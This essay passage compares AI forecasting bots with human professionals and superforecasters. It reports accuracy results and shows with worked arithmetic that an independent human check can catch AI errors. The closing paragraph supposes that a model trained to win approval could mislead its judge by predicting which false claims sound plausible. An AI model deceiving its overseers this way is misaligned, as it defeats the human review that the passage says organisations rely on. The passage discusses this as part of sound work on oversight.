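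### When AI forecasts as well as professionals

Human judgment makes sense as a standard for AI only while people are better than the AI, or at least make different mistakes. In forecasting, people have nearly lost their lead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

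A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a benchmark that scores AI models and superforecasters on the same questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that forecasters on the benchmark's market questions receive the current market price. Of 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, none had reliably beaten that price, so a program that copied it would have matched the best of them. The objection applies equally to the superforecasters. It weakens the evidence of parity on the market questions but doesn't show that people are ahead.

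A person who is less accurate than an AI can still help find its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, with the AI right on 27 and the person right on seven. Letting the person overrule the AI would therefore add errors, but rechecking those 34 questions would uncover seven of the AI's ten errors. For this to work, the person's verdict has to be independent, so the organisation should collect it before the person reads the AI's argument.

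The bots in the Metaculus tournament earn points for accuracy, so their makers have an incentive to improve it. But a model that forecasts as well as a professional could still mislead its judge if its developer trained it to win approval, and it would be better at predicting which false claims sound plausible.
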